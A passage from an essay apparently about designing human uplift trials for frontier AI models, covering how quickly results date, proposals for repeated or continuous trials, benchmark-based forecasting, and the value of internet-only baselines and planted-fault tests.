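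A trial with non-experts could be out of date before it is published. According to METR's post, four new frontier models were released during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. RAND's cyber trial finished in January 2026, and its results were published on 28 May. By then, the chatbots used in the trial were a poor guide to the help novices could get, because Claude Code could already solve the same challenges with models available in April.

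RAND's repeat used both a newer model and a coding agent instead of a chatbot, so it can't show which change mattered more. The three-arm trial would partly separate their effects if both AI arms used the same model. When a new model came out, the organisers could then tell whether the form of help still made a difference.

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, with cheaper benchmarks in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, but most of the costs were fixed, and adding another model would have been simple. He also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new people as models appear. An agent-building trial would suit this format well, since it needs two days per person and no laboratory. The organisers would have to replace some held-out requests each time, in case the models had been trained on the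 old ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a formula to predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores in the periods between trials. This could work for small updates to a model. But fitting the formula would require results from many trials, and one fitted to people using chatbots would have failed badly when coding agents arrived.

Some of the trial's findings would stay useful for longer than the headline result. The success rate with only the internet should change little from year to year if the organisers can keep AI out of that group's work, and every later trial could use that rate for comparison. The planted faults and the predictions would show how well people judge an agent they didn't write. That ability depends partly on the people, so it probably improves more slowly than the models do.
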